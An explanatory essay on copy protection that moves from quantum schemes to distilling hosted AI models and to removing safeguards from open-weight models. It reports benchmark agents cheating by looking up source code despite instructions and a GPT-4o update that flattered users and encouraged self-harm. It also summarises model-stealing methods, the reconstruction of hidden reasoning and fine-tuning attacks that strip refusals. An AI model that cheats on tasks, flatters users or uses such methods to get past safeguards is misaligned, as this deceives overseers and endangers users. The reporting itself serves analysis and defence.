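This is compatible with the earlier theorem, because a pirate must know how a box works to run it on encrypted data. The proof relies on two unproven assumptions: that learning with errors, a mathematical problem, is too hard for quantum computers, and that a suitable quantum form of homomorphic encryption exists. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) extended the result to protected programs that are only approximately correct. The functions in the proof were designed to defeat protection and have no other obvious use. They rule out a method that works for every unlearnable program, but a method could still work for all the programs that anyone wants to sell.

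Ananth and La Placa also suggested a weaker goal, "secure software leasing", in which pirates may make copies as long as the copies don't run on standard systems. In their example, Microsoft Office, free alternatives already exist, so Microsoft mainly needs to stop people from selling copies that Windows computers accept as genuine. Like a watermark that recorders must detect and refuse to copy, this depends on checks by other people's machines. Even this protection is impossible for the functions Ananth and La Placa constructed.

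### Passwords and television keys

The 2009 work included two designs for a quantum password checker that a customer could use but not copy. Aaronson could not prove that either design was secure. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) noted that nobody had broken either one yet, but described recognising passwords as "an extremely restricted functionality".

More than a decade later, researchers still knew how to protect only a very limited class of programs, according to *How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Coladangelo and Gunn, 2023). The paper proposed a quantum form of obfuscation that would protect every program as well as possible, though a learnable program cannot be protected at all. It also showed that, under further assumptions, this obfuscation would protect a large family of programs. In July 2026, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* removed one of those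 assumptions for part of that family, but its result still requires the quantum obfuscation.

*Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, August 2026) gave the first provably secure scheme for copy-protecting password checkers that meets a natural definition of security without an imaginary box. In the paper's test, a pirate divides one program between two people, who can't communicate afterwards. Both receive the same string of bits, which is the password half the time and random otherwise, and both have to recognise which it is. A program that rejects everything doesn't help, because half the strings are the real password. If the pirate gives one person the original and the other person guesses, both will be right half the time. The paper proves that no efficient pirate can do noticeably better, assuming that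 learning with errors is hard and that a strong kind of obfuscation exists.

The same techniques protect decryption keys. Behera and colleagues give the example of a television company that broadcasts an encrypted live event to subscribers with quantum keys. A subscriber couldn't make a second working key for a friend, but could still record the event off the screen and send the friend the recording.

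All these schemes require customers to have quantum computers that can preserve delicate states. When Aaronson wrote, laboratories could store qubits for a few seconds or, at most, minutes. For now, the theory is more useful for showing which kinds of copying any protection could prevent than for protecting actual programs.

### The price of an approximate copy

For programs, the counterpart of the analog hole is learnability. In both cases, a copier reconstructs what the seller delivered by using the product normally, however well the seller has hidden its inner workings. A camera can record a whole film in one playing, but someone copying a program usually gets a better copy with each additional query and has to decide when to stop paying for more.

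Even the password checker can be copied from its output if the password is short enough. If it used a four-digit PIN, a copier could try all 10,000 possibilities. Each extra bit in a random password doubles the work, so trying every possibility eventually becomes impractical.

Chess is an intermediate case. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program. Stockfish looks ahead through possible continuations, while the network had to judge each move without looking ahead. For about 530 million positions from 10 million online games, Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

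Those positions are only about 5 in every 10³⁴ possible ones, if the total is 10⁴². The network nevertheless played at grandmaster level against humans in fast games and solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 percent for Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, was 2299, and Stockfish's was 2711. By the usual formula, the network would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach". The network would have been an excellent substitute for Stockfish for a customer who wanted a strong opponent, though not for one who needed to beat Stockfish.

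Researchers have also imitated a video game from recordings. For *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) had a program play the 1993 shooter *DOOM* and recorded the screen together with the player's actions. They then trained a model to predict the next frame from the previous frames and actions. People can play the result at 20 frames per second. Human raters did only slightly better than chance at telling short clips of the imitation from clips of the real game. A recording of the screen alone would not have been enough, since the model had to learn which action led to which picture. The test is also weak evidence of how well the model imitates parts of the game that the recorded player rarely visited.

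For most software, an imitation that looks right isn't good enough. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 200 programs to rebuild, from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. The agents could run each program and read its documentation but couldn't read its code or use the internet. Almost 249,000 tests compared the rebuilt programs with the originals. None of the nine AI models reproduced any program completely. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs.

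These results date from May 2026, and stronger models have since come out. They also don't show how hard the programs are to learn, because Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 of the 1,000 steps allowed, at a cost of about $4 per program. In a separate trial, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. Three appeared to cheat on 20 to 36 percent of the programs, mostly by looking up the original source code. Copying available source code is much easier than reconstructing it from the program's behaviour.

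Copying a simple prediction model cost very little even in 2016. The largest copy that Tramèr and colleagues made on the service BigML took 4,013 queries. BigML's starting prices ranged from 10 cents to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the customer's subscription, so the copy would have cost about 40 cents to $20. A seller can charge more, limit the number of queries or give less detailed answers, but each of these also makes the service worse for paying customers.

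## Copying an AI model's abilities from its answers

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so customers receive its answers but not its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Its developer is therefore better placed than a film studio to prevent copying, but customers can still save the answers.

The first two premises of the argument against copy protection hold even more firmly for the answers themselves than for films. A copy of a text answer has exactly the same characters as the original, whereas filming a television blurs the picture. A developer who sold someone an essay would find it as hard as any publisher does to stop them from passing it on.

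Developers rarely mind if someone copies one answer, but they don't want rivals to copy the model's ability to produce new ones. A rival can try to do so by working out the model's parameters or by training another model to behave the same way.

### Working out the parameters

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied simple prediction models exactly by solving equations for their parameters. Nobody can do this for a whole large language model, but in 2024 two groups did it for a small part of one.

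A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its last step, it multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 4,096, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of the matrix. Someone who collects a few more than 4,096 lists can count how many are linearly independent, which reveals d. They can also work out the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

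Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The method can't recover a model's other layers. Finlayson and colleagues used the same structure to estimate that d was about 4,096 in the model then behind ChatGPT. Both methods needed information about the scores, which the services revealed at the time, and OpenAI and Google responded by restricting it.

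Training an imitation is more practical because, as Jiang (2026) points out in *DistillGuard*, the copier doesn't need to know how the original is built and can use standard training tools.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. In its simplest form, the copier:

1. collects prompts that exercise the ability they want, such as programming problems;
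2. sends them to the teacher and saves the answers;
3. throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code;
4. adjusts the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the saved answers, token by token;
5. tests the student on new problems and collects more answers where it is weak.

The student is usually a capable model already, so it doesn't have to learn everything from the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

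The teacher can also write exercises for the student or grade the student's attempts. With grading, the copier trains the student to get better grades, so the teacher's judgement shapes the student even if the student is never trained on the teacher's own answers.

#### What an ordinary customer doesn't get

The classic method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, uses more information than a hosted model normally gives its customers. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent, Melbourne 2 percent and everything else 1 percent. In the classic method, the student sees all of these numbers. If the teacher gives each word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces the sum

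−Σ p(w) log q(w),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne.

A customer of a hosted model sees only the word "Canberra", so the student model has to learn from it as if its probability had been 100 percent. A copier could estimate the actual probabilities by repeating the request and counting the replies, but measuring Sydney's 7 percent with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 650 requests (0.07 × 0.93 / 0.01²) for that one word in one sentence.

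A developer distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activations as well as its answers, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Outsiders usually have only the text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name for training on that text.

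A student model can still learn a good deal from text alone, especially if the text includes the teacher's working. Before answering, many models work through the problem step by step in a long reasoning trace. This trace shows the student how to reach an answer, and most large providers now hide it.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

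| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use over many steps |

The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce a substitute for the hidden trace. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly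 half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and in some cases from other firms that had seen the same activity. It didn't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it has long supported restricting chip exports to China and argues in the same post that the findings strengthen the case for doing so.

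OpenAI also made an accusation that month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategies. They also allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

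Reuters reported in November that US officials had already raised the complaint privately with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

Distillation is standard practice. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert quotes Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. When a lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another. Asked if that was a yes, he said "Partly." Lambert adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones, which is allowed because the Chinese developers publish them.

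### Making the answers harder to learn from

Film companies tried to send a picture that looked right on a television but recorded badly. AI developers similarly want to give answers that are useful to customers but no help in training another model.

Jiang tested nine ways of altering a teacher's answers. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model standing in for a hosted one, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each time, Jiang trained the student on the altered answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The table gives the results of the four strongest alterations, in percent. (The teacher's scores in the middle three rows follow from the proportional losses that Jiang reports.)

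| Alteration | Teacher's maths score | Student's maths score | Student's coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 67.8 | 91.5 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 72 | 69.4 | 90.2 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 60 | 66.6 | 93.9 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 68 | 64.4 | 93.3 |
| Reasoning removed | 12.6 | 31.4 | 93.9 |

Removing the reasoning was the only alteration that made the student much worse, and only in maths. Jiang suggests that the student can learn from code without an explanation because a program contains its own logic. The other alterations mostly hurt the customers. Giving wrong answers to 30 percent of prompts lowered the teacher's maths score by about 18 points and the student's by one.

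Jiang concludes that altering answers offers little protection, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the same student scored 71.2 percent on the same maths problems before any distillation. The two groups may have run the test differently, but if that figure is roughly right, Jiang's student learned no maths even from the teacher's unaltered answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether altering them would prevent such learning.

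The teacher's drop to 12.6 percent is also odd, because deleting the working after a model has finished shouldn't change its final answer. Commercial models don't show this drop. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that hides its reasoning, scores 91.4 percent on the same problems. Its customers can't check the working, which is a real but much smaller loss.

#### Reconstructing hidden reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hiding a model's reasoning protects it from being copied. They collected answers and reasoning traces from an open model that shows its reasoning, and summarized each trace briefly. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the full trace from the problem, the answer and the summary. Finally, they gave this second model the answers and short summaries that GPT-5.4 mini shows its customers, and trained a student model on the reconstructed traces. It is unknown whether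 these traces resemble GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning, but a copier only needs them to be effective training data.

Collecting 10,000 answers cost $173. The results below, in percent, are for one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. JEEBench is a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
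| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Traces reconstructed with the help of a weak open model | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| Traces reconstructed with the help of a strong open model | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| The strong open model's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 |
| (GPT-5.4 mini itself) | 91.4 | 85.1 |

Hiding the reasoning does block the obvious approach of training a student model directly on what the original model shows. Training on the visible answers made the student slightly worse, and adding the summaries made it much worse. Reconstructing the reasoning from the same material produced useful training data, and more of it helped. With 15,000 queries, the student reached 80.8 percent on MATH500.

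The gains were modest compared with the gap that remained. With the weak helper, the student rose about 3 points on JEEBench, while GPT-5.4 mini was still more than 50 points ahead. With the strong helper, DeepSeek's R1, the student rose 15 points, but it did just as well when trained on R1's own traces, which anyone can generate without querying an OpenAI model. R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the hosted model is much stronger than any open one, which is the case developers worry about. The experiment with the weak helper comes closest to testing that case. In coding, the reconstructed traces didn't help this student at all.

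*TraceForge* (2026), a follow-up, trains the reconstructing model to write in the style of the student's model family, since a mismatch in style may be one reason for the poor coding results. It also mentions research that recovered protected reasoning itself.

#### Poisoning the trace

A developer that wants to show its model's reasoning could instead try to make the trace harmful to a student model trained on it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher model chooses each token.

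The developer keeps a small stand-in for the unknown student. It calculates which change to the stand-in's parameters would make it worse at, say, maths, and makes two copies, one nudged slightly in that direction and one nudged the opposite way. Before the teacher writes a token, both copies estimate how likely each candidate is. If the worsened copy gives a candidate a higher probability than the improved copy does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse. The difference, divided by the size of the nudges, gives each candidate w a score Δ(w), and the teacher picks w with a probability proportional to

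exp(log p(w)/τ + λΔ(w)).

Here p(w) is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ controls how random the sampling is, and λ sets the strength of the poison. For example, suppose the teacher would write "so" 50 percent of the time, "thus" 40 percent and something else 10 percent. If τ is 1 and λΔ is −0.3 for "so", +0.3 for "thus" and zero for the rest, the probabilities become about 37, 53 and 10 percent. A reader wouldn't notice the change, but its effect accumulates over thousands of tokens.

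In one test on general-knowledge questions, an ordinary student scored 52 percent after learning from the teacher. The poison cut this to as low as 40 percent and lowered the teacher's score of 72 percent by about 4 points. On primary-school maths problems, the student fell from 65 to 56 percent and the teacher from 90 to 89. Making the teacher's choices more random lowered its accuracy by a similar amount but barely affected the student. Lowering the student's score below its level before distillation took more poison, which reduced the teacher's maths score to about 70 percent.

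Poisoning the trace is the closest counterpart to Macrovision, which depended on one circuit found in video recorders. The poison depends on different student models reacting alike, and it did work on a student from a different model family than the stand-in. But all the models were small, and in these experiments the method roughly doubled the computation needed to produce an answer. Hobbyists removed Macrovision's pulses, and a copier may similarly be able to clean the text, perhaps by having another model rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a copier could more simply ignore the poisoned trace and reconstruct one from the final answer.

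### Watching the customers

A developer can try to refuse service to people who want to copy its model's answers, without changing the answers themselves. A film player can't distinguish a television from a recorder, but the provider of a hosted model sees every request and can look for patterns that suggest copying.

It is hard to tell from a single request whether a user is trying to copy a model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common method of distillation also has harmless uses. For example, a teacher and a copier might both ask for a worked solution to a maths problem. Anthropic instead looks for variations on one prompt sent tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts that share payment methods or synchronise their requests. It has also tightened identity checks on the kinds of account that copiers exploited most, such as those for education and start-ups, and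 it shares what it learns with other AI companies.

David Rosenthal, a computer engineer, doubts that this can last. In *Distilling The Moat* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), he describes a network of about five million hijacked internet addresses that had been flooding a free-software site with requests, probably to collect training data. Spread across that many addresses, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to fewer than three each, few enough to look like an ordinary household trying out a free service. Copiers could also divide their requests among several companies' models. The comparison somewhat understates the risk of detection, because using Claude takes an account as well as an address, and accounts are harder to get. By Anthropic's figures, each fraudulent account averaged about 700 exchanges, which makes a pattern much easier to find.

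Detection also comes late. By the time Anthropic identified the three campaigns, the companies already had the 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic couldn't take them back. It can only make collecting more exchanges slower and more expensive.

#### Capture, circumvention and the law

Distillation on its own is capture, like filming a screen, but opening accounts under false names after a ban is closer to circumvention. Lambert makes the same distinction. He wants people to call what the Chinese companies did "jailbreaking or abuse", so that a ban on it doesn't also cover distillation, an ordinary research method.

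US law seems to draw the line there too. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the lawyer Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the kinds of property a developer might claim. Copyright protects a model's software, which distillation doesn't copy, but not answers that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Patents are a poor fit. Trade secrets have to be secret, and any account holder can see the answers. Breaking the terms of service isn't normally a computer crime, but using false identities to regain access after a provider has cut it off might be.

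AI developers therefore have less legal protection against copying than film studios do. A person who films a movie off a television screen and shares the recording infringes copyright, even without bypassing any copy protection. But saving a million answers from a legitimate account and training a model on them may be only a breach of contract.

### How much the copying contributes

Rosenthal argues that a language model can be copied through its answers, much as a website can be copied through its pages. A web server responds to each request with part of its data, so a visitor who makes enough requests can collect all of it. He writes that language models respond with "part of their model", so repeated queries could in principle replicate the whole. He concludes that the money spent on training buys very little protection from competitors.

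The comparison with a web server is too simple, because a visitor can save every page of a website, while a model computes a new answer to each new question. No collection of answers is complete, so the copier depends on the student model to generalise correctly from the ones it has. Rosenthal concedes that distillation copies only part of a model in practice. His better argument is that part is enough, since the companies that Anthropic accused already had good models and wanted only the abilities that theirs lacked.

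Lambert estimated that the companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, with Moonshot and MiniMax obtaining nearly all of them. The team behind Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of training data. Lambert thinks the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model, though he warns that training on another model's outputs sometimes makes the model being trained worse for unexpected reasons. His estimate depends heavily on his assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The September advisory's figure of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests that they were shorter.

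Either way, the price was low for a company that trains large models. At the $4.50 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini's output, 400 billion tokens would cost $1.8 million. A larger model would cost several times as much, but the advisory says the Chinese companies saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Rosenthal thinks low prices make distillation possible, and that developers can't easily raise them without losing the customers they need.

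However, copying a model's abilities takes more than collecting its answers. Lambert points out that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. The teacher model can supply the tasks and grade the attempts, but the student model has to generate the attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

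The most disputed figure in Anthropic's post is the smallest, the roughly 150,000 exchanges it counted for DeepSeek, which made one of China's strongest models. Lambert thinks so few exchanges would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Sokhansanj takes the figure as a sign that DeepSeek may have done little more than every AI company does. Rosenthal sees it as evidence that a company close to the frontier needs only a few exchanges to catch up.

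The figure covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so it can't settle the matter. According to CyberScoop's account of the September advisory, DeepSeek used four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini and one of Grok. The number of exchanges is also a crude measure of learning, because a few thousand well-chosen grades might improve a model more than a million routine answers.

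Officials and insiders disagree just as widely about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Sokhansanj wants a US government institute to study the question before Congress passes new restrictions. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, but only the companies could do this at full scale.

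A company that relies on copying also depends on the developer of the model it copies. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, argued in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

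### A lead measured in months

Developers of the best hosted models have only a limited lead over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. DSHR's Blog quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which in 2026 put the gap in cybersecurity skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months, also for cybersecurity. In December, using a broader set of benchmarks, Sebastian Raschka found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Because the tests differ, these figures don't show a steady trend.

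Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models don't measure distillation, because the gap would exist and change even if nobody copied anything. It narrows when open-weight developers find better methods or read about them in published research, and when closed developers delay a release. Benchmarks can also mislead. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

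Kimi K3 may be an example. Rosenthal wrote that it appeared close to the best models on benchmarks. But in a preliminary assessment that DSHR's Blog quotes, British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. If Moonshot trained it on 18 American models, as the advisory alleges, it still fell well short of the best of them on this task.

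For AI models, the third premise is only partly true. A distilled student can replace its teacher well on maths problems but poorly on longer, less familiar work. Customers who only need help with maths problems may switch, especially if the student is cheaper to run.

The fourth premise, that one copy is enough for everyone, holds only after a capable student model has been trained. One leaked film serves every viewer, but one saved answer teaches a student almost nothing, so the copier has to collect thousands or millions. A better teacher makes that collection out of date, as MiniMax's overnight switch to Anthropic's new model suggests. But once a student is good enough, its developer can publish its parameters, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do with their models. Other people can then download the ability without querying the original model.

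## Safeguards inside AI models that users can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters and can run them on a computer the developer doesn't control. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, that training has to work on the user's computer, which makes it a client-side protection. Bruce Schneier argued in 2000 that this kind of protection could not hold against an owner with a debugger.

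The developer is in some ways worse off than a film studio. A studio encrypts its film and hides the key, but the developer publishes the parameters unencrypted, because users want to adapt the model as well as run it. Users also benefit from the developer's loss of control. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open weights let them keep their data private and build on a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

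### Control, sharing and recall

Some safeguards are separate programs, such as a filter that checks each question and answer. Anyone running a downloaded model can easily disable these, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, but users can change them again by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work laborious.

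The US standards agency NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

Most users don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because others share the modified models. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the maker of one removal tool said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 modified models and had downloaded such models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person may account for many downloads, but they fit Schneier's point that an expert can package a skill as a program for everyone else.

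The public radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that people download modified models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary sites for sharing models and code. One congressman described the models as available on "kind of the black market" after a demonstration for members of Congress. Bruce Boyden argued that locks push stolen goods onto a black market that most customers avoid, but that hasn't happened with these models.

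The developer can't recall a downloaded model either. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Film DRM has licences that expire and keys that the industry can revoke, but a downloaded model needs no licence server and can run without an internet connection. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the parameters were public.

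A developer could imitate DRM more closely by tying a model to approved hardware, keeping part of it on a server, or releasing it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues see problems with each. Secure hardware is a barrier for smaller developers, and a model split between two computers is slow because they must communicate for every token. Existing methods for running encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. A model released in any of these ways would not be open-weight in the usual sense, though a developer could use one of them as a trial before a full release.

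### Locked abilities and missing ones

The argument against DRM depends on the premise that the seller must deliver the whole work. But a language model can be useful without containing every dangerous fact, just as a good encyclopedia can omit instructions for making a bomb, and users can't extract information that the developer left out of the model.

A locked ability can look the same as a missing one, since the model gives no useful help in either case. But if a little training on an unrelated subject restores the ability, the model's parameters must already have contained it.

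"Unlearning" is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, but it often only hides that knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a subject like virology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

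### Training a lock to resist removal

Tamper-resistant training tries to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In the best-known method, TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model to restore the forbidden ability. The developer measures how well the attack works, then adjusts the original model's parameters so that the same attack would work less well, while also training the model to stay good at ordinary tasks.

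Such defences have performed much better in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that developers train each defence against a narrow range of attacks.

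In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most effective version of each attack, but counted it only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They graded each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

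TAR lowered the worst harm score of one Llama model only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.76, and made the model perform much worse on ordinary questions. Even before any tampering, the TAR version scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it slightly reduced the average harm score of one and had no effect on the other two.

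The defences did better against weak attacks. In one test, the attacker was limited to 64 steps and only 2 percent of the training examples were harmful. A carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that adapts a model for its own purposes, because even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to remove them.

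Most of the models in these tests were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones were about as easy to tamper with. The grades measure whether a model's answer is detailed and convincing, not whether it is correct. A high grade shows that the model's safeguards have been removed, but how dangerous that is depends on what the model can do without them.

### Leaving knowledge out

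In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, so that anyone who bypassed the safeguards would find little of it. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

The researchers flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, such as "pathogen". A small AI model could then check whether a flagged document was really about a dangerous subject. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, 8.4 percent of the total. For a shorter final phase, they tried both methods. The keyword list alone removed 9.4 percent of documents, and adding the second check reduced this to 5 percent. Filtering used less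 than 1 percent as much computing power as training the model.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. A model could score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. These models showed no loss of knowledge outside biology.

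O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subjects at all, as expected if that knowledge was missing.

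Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A news article about a war may contain two sentences about a disease, and removing the whole article wastes the rest. They marked the tokens they wanted to filter and either didn't train the model to predict them or hid them from it altogether. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

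When the marked tokens were hidden during training, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Filtering also worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. Restoring normal medical ability took about 13 times as much fine-tuning after filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

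A developer can combine filtering with a lock. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the models with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but didn't refuse other questions more often. Rathi and Radford think this is because these models only have to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

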